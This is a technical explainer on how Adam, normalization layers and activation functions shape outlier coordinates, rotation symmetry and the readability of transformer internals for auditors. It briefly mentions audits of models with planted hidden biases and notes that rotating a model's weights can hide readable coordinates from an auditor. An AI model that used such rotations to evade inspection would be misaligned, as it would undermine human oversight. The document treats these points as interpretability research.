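# How optimizers, normalization and activation functions affect whether a model's internals can be read

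## Background: coordinates, directions and what an auditor needs

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. One intended use is auditing, in which an outsider examines a finished model's internals for behaviour that ordinary testing might miss. How much an audit can find depends partly on the developers' earlier engineering decisions. They choose an optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates (usually Adam), and normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a manageable scale. They also choose an activation function, the nonlinear step without which the MLP layers described below would be plain matrix multiplication. Developers make these choices for speed and stability, but they can also affect whether the concepts a network learns line up with single numbers in its internal vectors or are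 spread across thousands of them. A model is auditable if an outsider can find its internal computation, describe it in words and test that description by intervening on the computation.

### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding table assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Each entry of a vector is a coordinate (some papers say channel or dimension). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

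Two kinds of block do the adding. An attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a score against that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a mixture of what it read from those tokens, weighted accordingly. An MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies the activation function to each number on its own, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. A neuron is one entry of that longer list. (Many recent models use two input matrices and multiply their outputs together entry by entry, with the activation function on one of the two.)

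Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the layout that the Llama models use and that many other open models have followed. For either kind of block $F$, the update is

$$x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{norm}(x)), \qquad \mathrm{norm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Researchers call this arrangement pre-norm because each block normalizes its input but not its output. The normalization shown is RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a fixed length. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Both change only the copy of the stream that enters a block, so whatever a block adds to the stream stays there, whatever its size, unless a later block adds its opposite. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

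An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has coordinates.

### Features, directions and superposition

Interpretability researchers describe the contents of these vectors in terms of features, which are roughly properties of the input that a network detects and uses, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a noun. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features are hard to define satisfactorily. They hesitate to define features as whatever humans find understandable, since a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical regularity that nobody has recognized yet. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would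 reliably devote a neuron.

The usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the activation vector is the sum $\sum_i a_i w_i$. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an image model in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the model's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with its vector for a picture showing both. The match was close, and over ten such examples it beat a calibrated baseline ($p < 10^{-5}$). Adding the raw pixels did no better than the baseline ($p \approx 0.88$). However, the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept is linear, is false for some models.

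A basis is a set of $d$ axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers. A representation is basis-aligned if every feature direction $w_i$ points along a single axis, and partially aligned if each $w_i$ has only a few nonzero entries. With full alignment, an auditor can tell how strongly a feature is present by looking up one number.

Superposition makes a network's internals harder to read. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has coordinates by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $d$. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues studied this interference in small networks that had to pass five synthetic features of unequal importance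 through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs with opposite directions within each pair, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sparse features are seldom active together, so their overlap causes little interference. *Toy Models* leaves open how far the geometry of such small networks carries over to large ones.

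When there are more features than axes, some coordinates must take part in several features, which makes them polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens or proper names depending on context, and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, but there are others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much of the apparent mixing comes from a neuron generalizing recursively across related patterns. If that is right, some neurons that look incoherent have a single explanation that nobody has yet stated.

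### The rotation symmetry of the residual stream

Should anyone expect features to line up with the coordinates of the residual stream in the first place? A short argument says no. Take any rotation matrix $R$ (strictly, any orthogonal matrix, which also allows reflections). Replace the embedding of every token by its rotated version. Replace every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream by $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to it by $RW_{\text{out}}$. Then follow a vector through one block:

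1. The stream now holds $Rx$ where it used to hold $x$.
2. A rotation preserves length, so $\mathrm{norm}(Rx) = R\,\mathrm{norm}(x)$.
3. The block reads $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R\,\mathrm{norm}(x) = W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{norm}(x)$, exactly as before, and its nonlinear part therefore receives the same input as before.
4. The block's output comes out multiplied by $R$, and adding it to $Rx$ gives the rotated version of the old sum.

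The same holds at every layer, and the unembedding matrix, which also reads from the stream, cancels the rotation at the end. The new model has different weights and numbers in every coordinate, but it computes the same function. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) state this as a theorem in *SliceGPT* and use it to compress models. *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to rotate trained models into a form that runs in 4-bit arithmetic.

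The theorem has two conditions. First, every matrix must share the same $R$, because the additions in the stream only make sense if both terms use the same axes. Second, RMSNorm layers usually include a learned scale for each coordinate, which must first be multiplied into the next matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but Ashkboos and colleagues show that the neighbouring matrices can absorb this step too.

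Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, measured what happens when the conditions fail. They took a randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters and recorded the largest change in its next-token predictions. A shared rotation changed essentially nothing with RMSNorm and very little with LayerNorm, but giving each matrix its own rotation changed the predictions significantly. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated a trained language model with 200 million parameters. Its loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

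So nothing in the architecture makes coordinate 17 more meaningful than any other direction. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would spread over all of them and contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length to each, which is under 3% in a model with 1,280 coordinates. But many equivalent sets of weights compute the same function, and this argument doesn't show which of them training will reach. Trained models do have special coordinates, which the three researchers provisionally attribute to the Adam optimizer.

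The symmetry can also make auditing harder, because anyone who holds the weights can rotate the model so that any readable coordinates disappear, without reducing its capability. Someone who knows $R$ can undo the rotation exactly.

### Why MLP neurons are different

The argument fails inside an MLP block because the activation function acts on each number separately. For example, the activation function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. Because the rotation changes the result, no change to the surrounding matrices can compensate for a general rotation of the neurons. They can still compensate for reordering the neurons, which leaves the set of axes unchanged.

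A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. In the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, the only vectors in a transformer that have one by design are the tokens, the attention patterns and the MLP activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the word "neuron" meaningless where no privileged basis exists. A privileged basis is necessary for readable neurons but not sufficient. It encourages features to align with the axes, but superposition can still prevent this. Elhage and colleagues report that they had good theoretical reasons to expect readable MLP neurons but mostly could not read them.

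### What an audit involves

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. For an auditor, this means finding the units behind a behaviour, stating what they do, and intervening to test that statement. A typical intervention, called patching, copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model is completing "the capital of France is", and the auditor overwrites some of its activations with those from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the overwritten part carries whatever distinguishes the two prompts. The test doesn't show whether that part also carries what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for too often skipping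 validation and treating hypotheses as conclusions.

AI agents now carry out some audits. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an investigator agent tools for examining models with hidden behaviours. The black-box tools only vary how the agent prompts or samples the model, while the white-box tools read or modify its activations. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent tries to recover a bias that researchers planted in models for clinical use, and can use two of its limited turns to get a readout of the internals. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that tended to put their bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). The pattern was similar when the agent also had white-box readouts, so the audits still depended on what the model revealed in text.

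Five techniques recur in work on readable internals.

- Reading neurons means collecting the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and looking for what they have in common. The method can produce a plausible story for an arbitrary direction as well, so the story needs a separate test.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled concept from activations, and its weights give a direction for that concept. It detects correlation, and the network may make no use of the information that the probe finds.
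- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The rewriting loses information: with a dictionary of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.
- Circuit finding searches for the part of a network that suffices for a given behaviour, usually by patching components and discarding those that make no difference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement.
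- Attribution estimates how much each component contributed to an output, usually from gradients, without a separate run for every component. The estimate is a linear approximation to the true effect and is sometimes a poor one.

These techniques depend on the axes to different degrees. If someone rotates the residual stream, they can rotate a linear probe's weights or a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to match and lose nothing. They can't make a similar adjustment when reading coordinates one at a time.

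### Special, large, understandable

Discussions of readable internals often conflate three properties of a coordinate. A coordinate is special if the architecture or training treats its axis differently from a random direction. It is large if its values are far above those of other coordinates. It is understandable if a person can say what it represents or does, and that claim is still supported when tested by an intervention.

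A strong feature pointing in a random direction would spread thinly over all coordinates, so a value much larger than the rest on one coordinate suggests that its axis is special. A special axis need not carry large values, however, because the axes of an MLP layer are special by construction, whatever the size of the values on them. Size also depends partly on the choice of axes, since a rotation of the kind *QuaRot* applies can spread an extreme value over all the coordinates without changing the model's output.

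Neither property makes a coordinate understandable. Sun and colleagues studied massive activations, which occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens and are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal. They conclude that, after normalization, these values give the affected tokens nearly constant representations, which work like extra parameters of the model and carry almost no information about the particular text. An auditor who assumes the largest values matter most might therefore look for a concept that these values don't encode. Training can also suppress them without making the model worse at language.

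An auditor can understand how a model represents a concept even if no single coordinate corresponds to it. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a usable gender direction, although no single axis represents gender. But the auditor has to find the direction first, which requires either a concept to look for or a method, such as a sparse autoencoder, that proposes candidates.

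## How basis alignment, outliers and capability cost are measured

Several statistics measure whether a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and some also give evidence that the coordinate axes differ from other directions. None of them shows whether a person can understand a coordinate. Most come from engineers who wanted to run models in lower-precision arithmetic.

### Quantization and the threshold of 6

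Models usually hold their numbers in 16 bits. Quantization rounds them to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory and allows faster multiplication. The most common scheme, absmax quantization, stretches a group of numbers so that the largest just fits the available range. For 8 bits the rule is

$$x_i \mapsto \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right).$$

Multiplying the result by $\max_j|x_j|/127$ recovers an approximation of $x_i$, and the difference from the original is the quantization error. A single large value makes the steps coarser for every number in its group. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, gives an example with ten numbers, nine of them between −2.11 and 0.34 and the tenth −67. Without the −67, the steps are about 0.017 wide and the other nine numbers barely change. When it is included, the steps are 0.53 wide, three of the numbers become zero, and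 −0.28, −0.38 and −0.53 all become −0.53. The mean error is 0.12, compared with 0.015 for typical vectors without an outlier.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, avoided the problem by keeping the few outlier coordinates in 16 bits and rounding the other 99.9% of values to 8. This halved memory use, so a 175-billion-parameter model could run on a single server with consumer graphics cards. They found that predictions stopped getting worse once they kept every coordinate containing a value of magnitude 6 or more in 16 bits. When they counted outliers for analysis, they also required the same coordinate to reach 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. They chose these cut-offs so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier.

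Elhage and colleagues kept only the condition on magnitude. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude somewhere in the test text. Dettmers and colleagues count at most seven in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and their stricter rule probably explains much of the difference. With a fixed threshold, the count also depends on the scale of the residual stream, which is arbitrary. Doubling the embeddings and everything the blocks write to the residual stream puts more values above 6, but the model still computes the same function because normalization cancels the change.

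Quantization is also why there is so much research on outliers. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, call massive activations the main obstacle to low-precision training and inference. Removing that obstacle saves money every time the model runs, or lets it fit on a phone. Auditing has offered no comparable practical benefit. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, mention interpretability as a reason to study outliers, but the practical benefit they measure is lower quantization error.

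### Kurtosis

Kurtosis doesn't depend on scale. For one token's vector $x$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over its $d$ coordinates, it is

$$\mathrm{kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}.$$

The fourth power lets the largest values dominate, and dividing by $\sigma^4$ cancels the overall size. Elhage and colleagues average this quantity over many tokens. They argue that it should equal 3 if the axes are arbitrary:

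1. If no axis is special, every feature points in a random direction.
2. To pick a random direction, one can draw each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and rescale the vector to length 1. This works because a cloud of points drawn this way looks the same after any rotation.
3. The activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Each coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, which is itself Gaussian.
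4. The average fourth power of a Gaussian with mean zero is $3\sigma^4$, so the kurtosis is 3.

Their trained model had values far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations brought the values to almost exactly 3, as expected from the argument.

Papers define kurtosis differently. Some subtract 3, so that a Gaussian scores zero, and call the result excess kurtosis. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) use excess kurtosis in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, and compute it over a whole matrix of activations or over blocks of 16 by 16 numbers instead of over one token.

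He and colleagues wanted to detect coordinates that are large across many tokens. They first compute the root-mean-square size $s_j$ of each coordinate over $n$ tokens, and then take the ratio of moments of those sizes:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_{t,j}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(X) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This measure is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and approaches $d$ if one coordinate is far larger than the rest. Its baseline for arbitrary axes depends on how varied the tokens are. If every token had the same randomly oriented vector, the value would be about 3, but over many varied tokens the coordinates' sizes even out and it falls towards 1. A score of 1.2 on this measure and a score of 3 on the single-token measure can therefore describe equally unremarkable coordinates.

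### The max-to-median ratio

The second measure that He and colleagues use is closer to the rounding problem. For each token they divide the largest absolute value by the median one, and they usually average the result over tokens:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\max_j |x_{t,j}|}{\mathrm{median}_j |x_{t,j}|}.$$

The maximum sets the width of the rounding steps, and the median is the size of a typical number that must not be lost in rounding. The ratio of maximum to median is at least 1 and has no upper limit.

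The result depends on when the averaging is done. Suppose that at every token one coordinate has size 100 and the rest have size 1, but the large coordinate changes from token to token. The ratio above is 100. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) first averages each coordinate's absolute value over tokens, then divides the largest average by the median. With many tokens, this gives a value near 1 on the same data, because no coordinate is persistently large. Dong and colleagues saw spikes drift between coordinates in this way early in training and later settle in a fixed few.

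The ratio of the largest value to the median can also be misleading during training. McClendon and colleagues saw it rise while the largest value fell, because the median fell faster. They avoid the common definition of a massive activation (a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median) because small models show the same pattern at lower values.

### A worked example

For example, a vector might have 1,000 coordinates, 999 of size 1 and one of size 100, with mixed signs so that the average is close to zero. The mean of the squares is $(999 + 10{,}000)/1{,}000 = 10.999$, and the mean of the fourth powers is about 100,001. The moment ratio is therefore $100{,}001/10.999^2 \approx 827$, and the max-to-median ratio is 100.

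Rotating the vector at random leaves its length at about 105, but makes its coordinates look like 1,000 draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 3.3. Their median size is about 2.2 and the largest is about 11.

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | 105 | 105 |
| Moment ratio (kurtosis) | 827 | about 3 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 100 | about 5 |
| Coordinates above 6 | 1 | about 70 |

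The rotation loses no information. The threshold count moves in the opposite direction from the other two measures because the rotation spreads the length of the one large coordinate across several coordinates.

Rounding to 4 bits stores each coordinate as a whole number of steps, from −7 to 7. Before the rotation, each step is about 14 wide, so all 999 small coordinates become zero. After the rotation, each step is about 1.6 wide, and most coordinates keep a usable value. *QuaRot* relies on this effect in real models. But if each of the 999 small coordinates held its own feature, an auditor could no longer read those features one coordinate at a time after the rotation.

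### What the measures miss

A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove there isn't one. If each coordinate held exactly one feature and the strengths of the features followed a Gaussian distribution, the features would align perfectly with the coordinates and the kurtosis would still be 3. They think this case is unlikely because many features are probably sparse.

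Sparse features also raise the value, but much less than an outlier does. If 100 of 1,000 coordinates are active with size 1 and the rest are zero, the moment ratio is 10. In the worked example, one coordinate of size 100 raised it to 827, and the ratio would be similarly high whether or not the other 999 coordinates were aligned with features. A very high kurtosis is therefore mostly a sign of a few extreme coordinates, and we can infer little from it about the rest.

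*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests alignment more directly, by checking whether activations concentrate around particular directions. It compared a random basis, the standard basis and the basis privileged by the activation function, and found a signal only in the last. With some activation functions, the activations avoided the privileged directions. In one image network, some of the aligned neurons responded to sea and sky, vehicles or eyes, which the paper treats as preliminary evidence that a person can understand them.

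A coordinate's importance to the model does not show that it carries a readable concept. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026), deleting the dominant coordinate from the input to the blocks that mix information between tokens raised one model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing the coordinate with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model's predictions therefore depended on the coordinate being large, but depended little on how it varied with the text.

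These measures are inconsistent even as predictors of quantization error. He et al. found a strong correlation between kurtosis and quantization error in models with 125 million parameters. Standard pre-norm models trained with Adam had kurtosis above 25, and their perplexity rose by more than 40 under 8-bit rounding. Models with a redesigned block had kurtosis of 12 or less, and their perplexity rose by less than 1. Among the standard models, however, the one with the highest kurtosis had the smallest rise in perplexity.

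Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, found almost no correlation when they compared six optimizers under 4-bit rounding. Models trained with Shampoo, an alternative to Adam, had the highest max-to-median ratios but generally kept the most accuracy. To explain this, the researchers followed the relative error through the network. If $h_\ell$ is the activation vector after step $\ell$ and $h_\ell^{q}$ is its quantized counterpart, the error is

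$$R_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell^{q} - h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}.$$

Nearly all of the error at a given step carried over from earlier steps, whereas outlier measures relate only to the new error that each step adds. The value of $R_\ell$ at the output did predict accuracy. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion from fine-tuned models, in which kurtosis explained only part of the difference in robustness between optimizers.

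### How researchers express capability cost

A change to training that removes outliers or makes a model easier to read may also make it less capable. The basic measure of capability is the loss, the average of $-\log p$ over a test text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, so the loss of 3.02 in the model that Elhage and colleagues rotated is a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A percentage change in loss is not the same percentage change in perplexity. At a loss of 3, a 1% increase in loss is 0.03 nats, which raises perplexity by about 3%. Dong and colleagues report that their method cut the gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

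Researchers also have to decide at what point in training to compare two models. Comparing them after the same number of training steps shows what a developer would lose by switching methods at a fixed budget. But Dettmers and colleagues found more outlier coordinates in models with lower perplexity, so a model trained with a worse method may have fewer outliers only because it has learned less. Vlassis and colleagues, and Vemula, therefore compare models that have reached the same loss.

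When models are compared at equal loss, the comparison has to include the extra compute one of them needed to reach that loss. The percentage increase in compute can be much larger than the original percentage gap in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model with 1% higher loss would need about 22% more compute to catch up. A method can also make each training step slower or more compute-intensive. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a total training overhead of 2% for its method. Vlassis and colleagues use model size as the measure instead of compute. For each optimizer, they fit a number $\rho$ such that a model with $N$ parameters trained in 4 bits performs like a 16-bit model with $\rho N$ parameters.

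Downstream scores, meaning accuracy on benchmark questions, are closer to what users care about than the loss is, but the two can rank models differently. After 4-bit rounding, the 500-million-parameter model that Vlassis and colleagues trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy of the six models and also the worst loss.

Some methods don't change training but add computation each time the model runs. *QuaRot* can fold its rotation of the residual stream into the weights, which adds no computation at run time, but its rotations inside the attention and MLP blocks need extra operations. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 4-bit arithmetic saved more time than those operations took, making prompt processing up to 3.33 times faster while raising perplexity by at most 0.47. An auditor who needed similar operations to make a model readable would have no such saving to offset them.

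## Why Adam treats coordinates as special

A transformer computes the same function if its residual stream is rotated and its weights are adjusted to match. Yet the coordinates of trained models differ markedly from one another, so something in training must distinguish the axes. The main candidate is Adam, because it sets each weight's step size separately, based on that weight's past gradients.

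### The two update rules

An optimizer works from the gradient $g$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates $g$ from a small batch of text and moves the weights $w$ a fixed multiple of it downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A common variant, SGD with momentum, uses a running average of recent gradients in place of $g$.

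Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t\odot g_t - v_{t-1}),$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the square root and division also act on each entry separately. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

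If a weight's gradient stays the same from step to step, the gradient's size cancels, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ each time. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ is small compared with $\sqrt{\hat v}$ and the weight barely moves. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) accordingly describes Adam as a smoothed version of sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Adam is a diagonal preconditioner, since scaling each weight's step separately amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix.

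### Why only SGD is rotation equivariant

An optimizer is rotation equivariant if rotating the parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards gives the same model as training without the rotation. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) give a short proof that SGD has this property in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. Let $f$ be the loss, and let $f_R(w) = f(R^\top w)$ be the same loss in rotated coordinates, so that the point $w$ becomes $Rw$.

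1. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_R$ at $Rw$ is $R\,\nabla f(w)$.
2. SGD therefore moves from $Rw$ to $Rw - \eta R\,\nabla f(w) = R\,(w - \eta\nabla f(w))$.
3. This is the rotated version of the ordinary step, so the two runs still match before the next step, and so on to the end of training.

The argument still holds with momentum, because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their average. It fails for Adam because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring then rotating gives a different result from rotating then squaring.

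At Adam's first step, the bias-corrected averages are $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g\odot g$, so the update is $g/(|g|+\varepsilon)$, which is almost exactly the sign of each entry of $g$. If the gradient is $(3, 1)$, SGD steps along $(3, 1)$ and Adam steps along $(1, 1)$, leaving out the minus sign that both steps share.

If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, so that they point along $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the same gradient has coordinates $(2\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$, or about $(2.83, -1.41)$. Adam reduces these to $(1, -1)$. In the original axes, that step is $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which lies along $(1, 0)$. SGD leaves the coordinates unchanged, so its step in the original axes is still $(3, 1)$.

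To a first approximation, both of Adam's steps reduce the loss by similar amounts ($4\eta$ and $4.24\eta$). The steps have the same length but point 45 degrees apart, only because they were computed using different axes.

For a few rotations, rotating the gradient rotates Adam's step in the same way. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that these are exactly the signed permutations, which reorder the axes and may reverse some of them. To rule out other rotations, the proof starts with a gradient that points along a single axis, so Adam's step has size 1 along that axis. After a rotation, the gradient may have several nonzero entries, and Adam turns each of them into $+1$ or $-1$. The result matches the rotated original step only if every nonzero entry of the rotated axis is already $\pm1$. A vector of length 1 can have only one such entry, so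 the rotation must carry each axis onto an axis, possibly reversed.

### From weights to activations

Adam acts on weights, but the unusual coordinates appear in activations. Weights and activations are connected because each row of a matrix that writes to the residual stream produces one coordinate of the stream. Rotating the stream changes every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and together these changes rotate the parameters.

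Under SGD, a model that starts from rotated weights ends up as a rotated version of the model it would otherwise have become. Developers usually draw the initial weights from a Gaussian distribution, which favours no orientation. SGD is therefore as likely to reach a given model as any rotated copy of it, so no coordinate of the stream should stand out from a random direction. This holds only if the normalization layers have no learned scale for each coordinate, since such a scale would itself distinguish the axes. The argument fails for Adam because rotating the initial weights does not generally produce a rotated version of the same final model. Adam could therefore cause special coordinates, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

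### Eliminating the other suspects

Dettmers had reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any others in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues asked why such large values occur on single coordinates. In their 200-million-parameter model, the number of coordinates whose values ever exceeded 6 grew with depth. They considered Adam, LayerNorm and rounding in the computer's arithmetic as possible causes.

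LayerNorm depends slightly on the choice of axes because it subtracts the average across coordinates and learns a separate scale for each one. The researchers replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that learns one scale for the whole vector and so works the same way however the coordinate system is rotated. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm was not the source of the outliers.

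Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein proposed the rounding hypothesis. Computers store a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses the small one's last digits. A network might therefore do better if it kept strong and weak features in different coordinates. A trained model that relied on this arrangement should get noticeably worse after a random rotation. Rotations did raise the trained model's loss on average, but by far less than the variation between random seeds. The finished model's forward pass therefore did not noticeably depend on such an arrangement, though rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

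To test that, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted between the blocks and the residual stream. In the "shared rotation" model, every block reads through the same rotation and writes through its inverse, so the blocks share one set of axes while the stream uses another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two blocks share axes. Neither change affects which functions the network can represent. The loss curves differed slightly at first, but both models matched the baseline within about a billion tokens.

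In both models, the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. In the axes that the blocks use, the same activations were about as heavy-tailed in the shared-rotation model as in the baseline, while the independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, mainly in its early layers.

The outliers thus follow the axes in which the weights are stored, which are also the axes in which Adam keeps its averages. If imprecise addition in the stream had caused them, they should have appeared in the stream's axes. The weak effect under independent rotations suggests that each block contributes little and large outliers build up only when many blocks share the same axes.

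Elhage and colleagues still called their conclusion about Adam provisional, and they were right to, because they had trained every model with Adam. They suspected Adam because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation left after they had excluded the others, and that reasoning is only as reliable as their list of candidates. They acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible, and they left further experiments to others.

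### Changing the optimizer

The next experiment is to train the same model with SGD, which takes little compute at small scale. A transformer with 12 million parameters can learn to write coherent text from TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, in under 15 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. With Adam, such a model develops clear outlier dimensions and its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rises above 100, whereas with SGD and momentum its excess kurtosis stays near 0 throughout training. SGD with momentum needs about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss.

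This is good evidence about that model. Both runs used the same architecture and data, and the SGD run lasted long enough to reach the same loss, so it didn't avoid outliers by learning less. But the model is more than ten times smaller than the one Elhage and colleagues studied, and its training text is unusually simple. A result at this size can't show whether larger models also have other sources of outliers.

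Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *From Attention to Activation*, using a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model and ordinary web text. To remove some other possible causes, they used RMSNorm with a single learned scale and a modified softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) that lets the weights sum to less than one. They then varied the optimizer.

| Optimizer | Training length | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
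|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1× | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 1× | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 8× | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD | 8× | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| Adam in rotated axes | 1× | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp divides by a running average of squared gradients, as Adam does, but has no momentum. It still produced high kurtosis, which suggests that the division is the cause. SGD with momentum, given eight times as much training, predicted text better than Adam but had a low kurtosis of 5.0. Momentum is rotation equivariant, so the excess over 3 probably has some other source, which the paper doesn't identify.

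The last row isolates the effect of the axes most directly. For each parameter, Kaul and colleagues multiplied the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, ran Adam on the result, and multiplied the step by the matrix's inverse. Adam still scaled its steps adaptively, but along axes unrelated to the model's coordinates. The model reached almost the same perplexity in the same number of steps, and kurtosis fell to 3.0.

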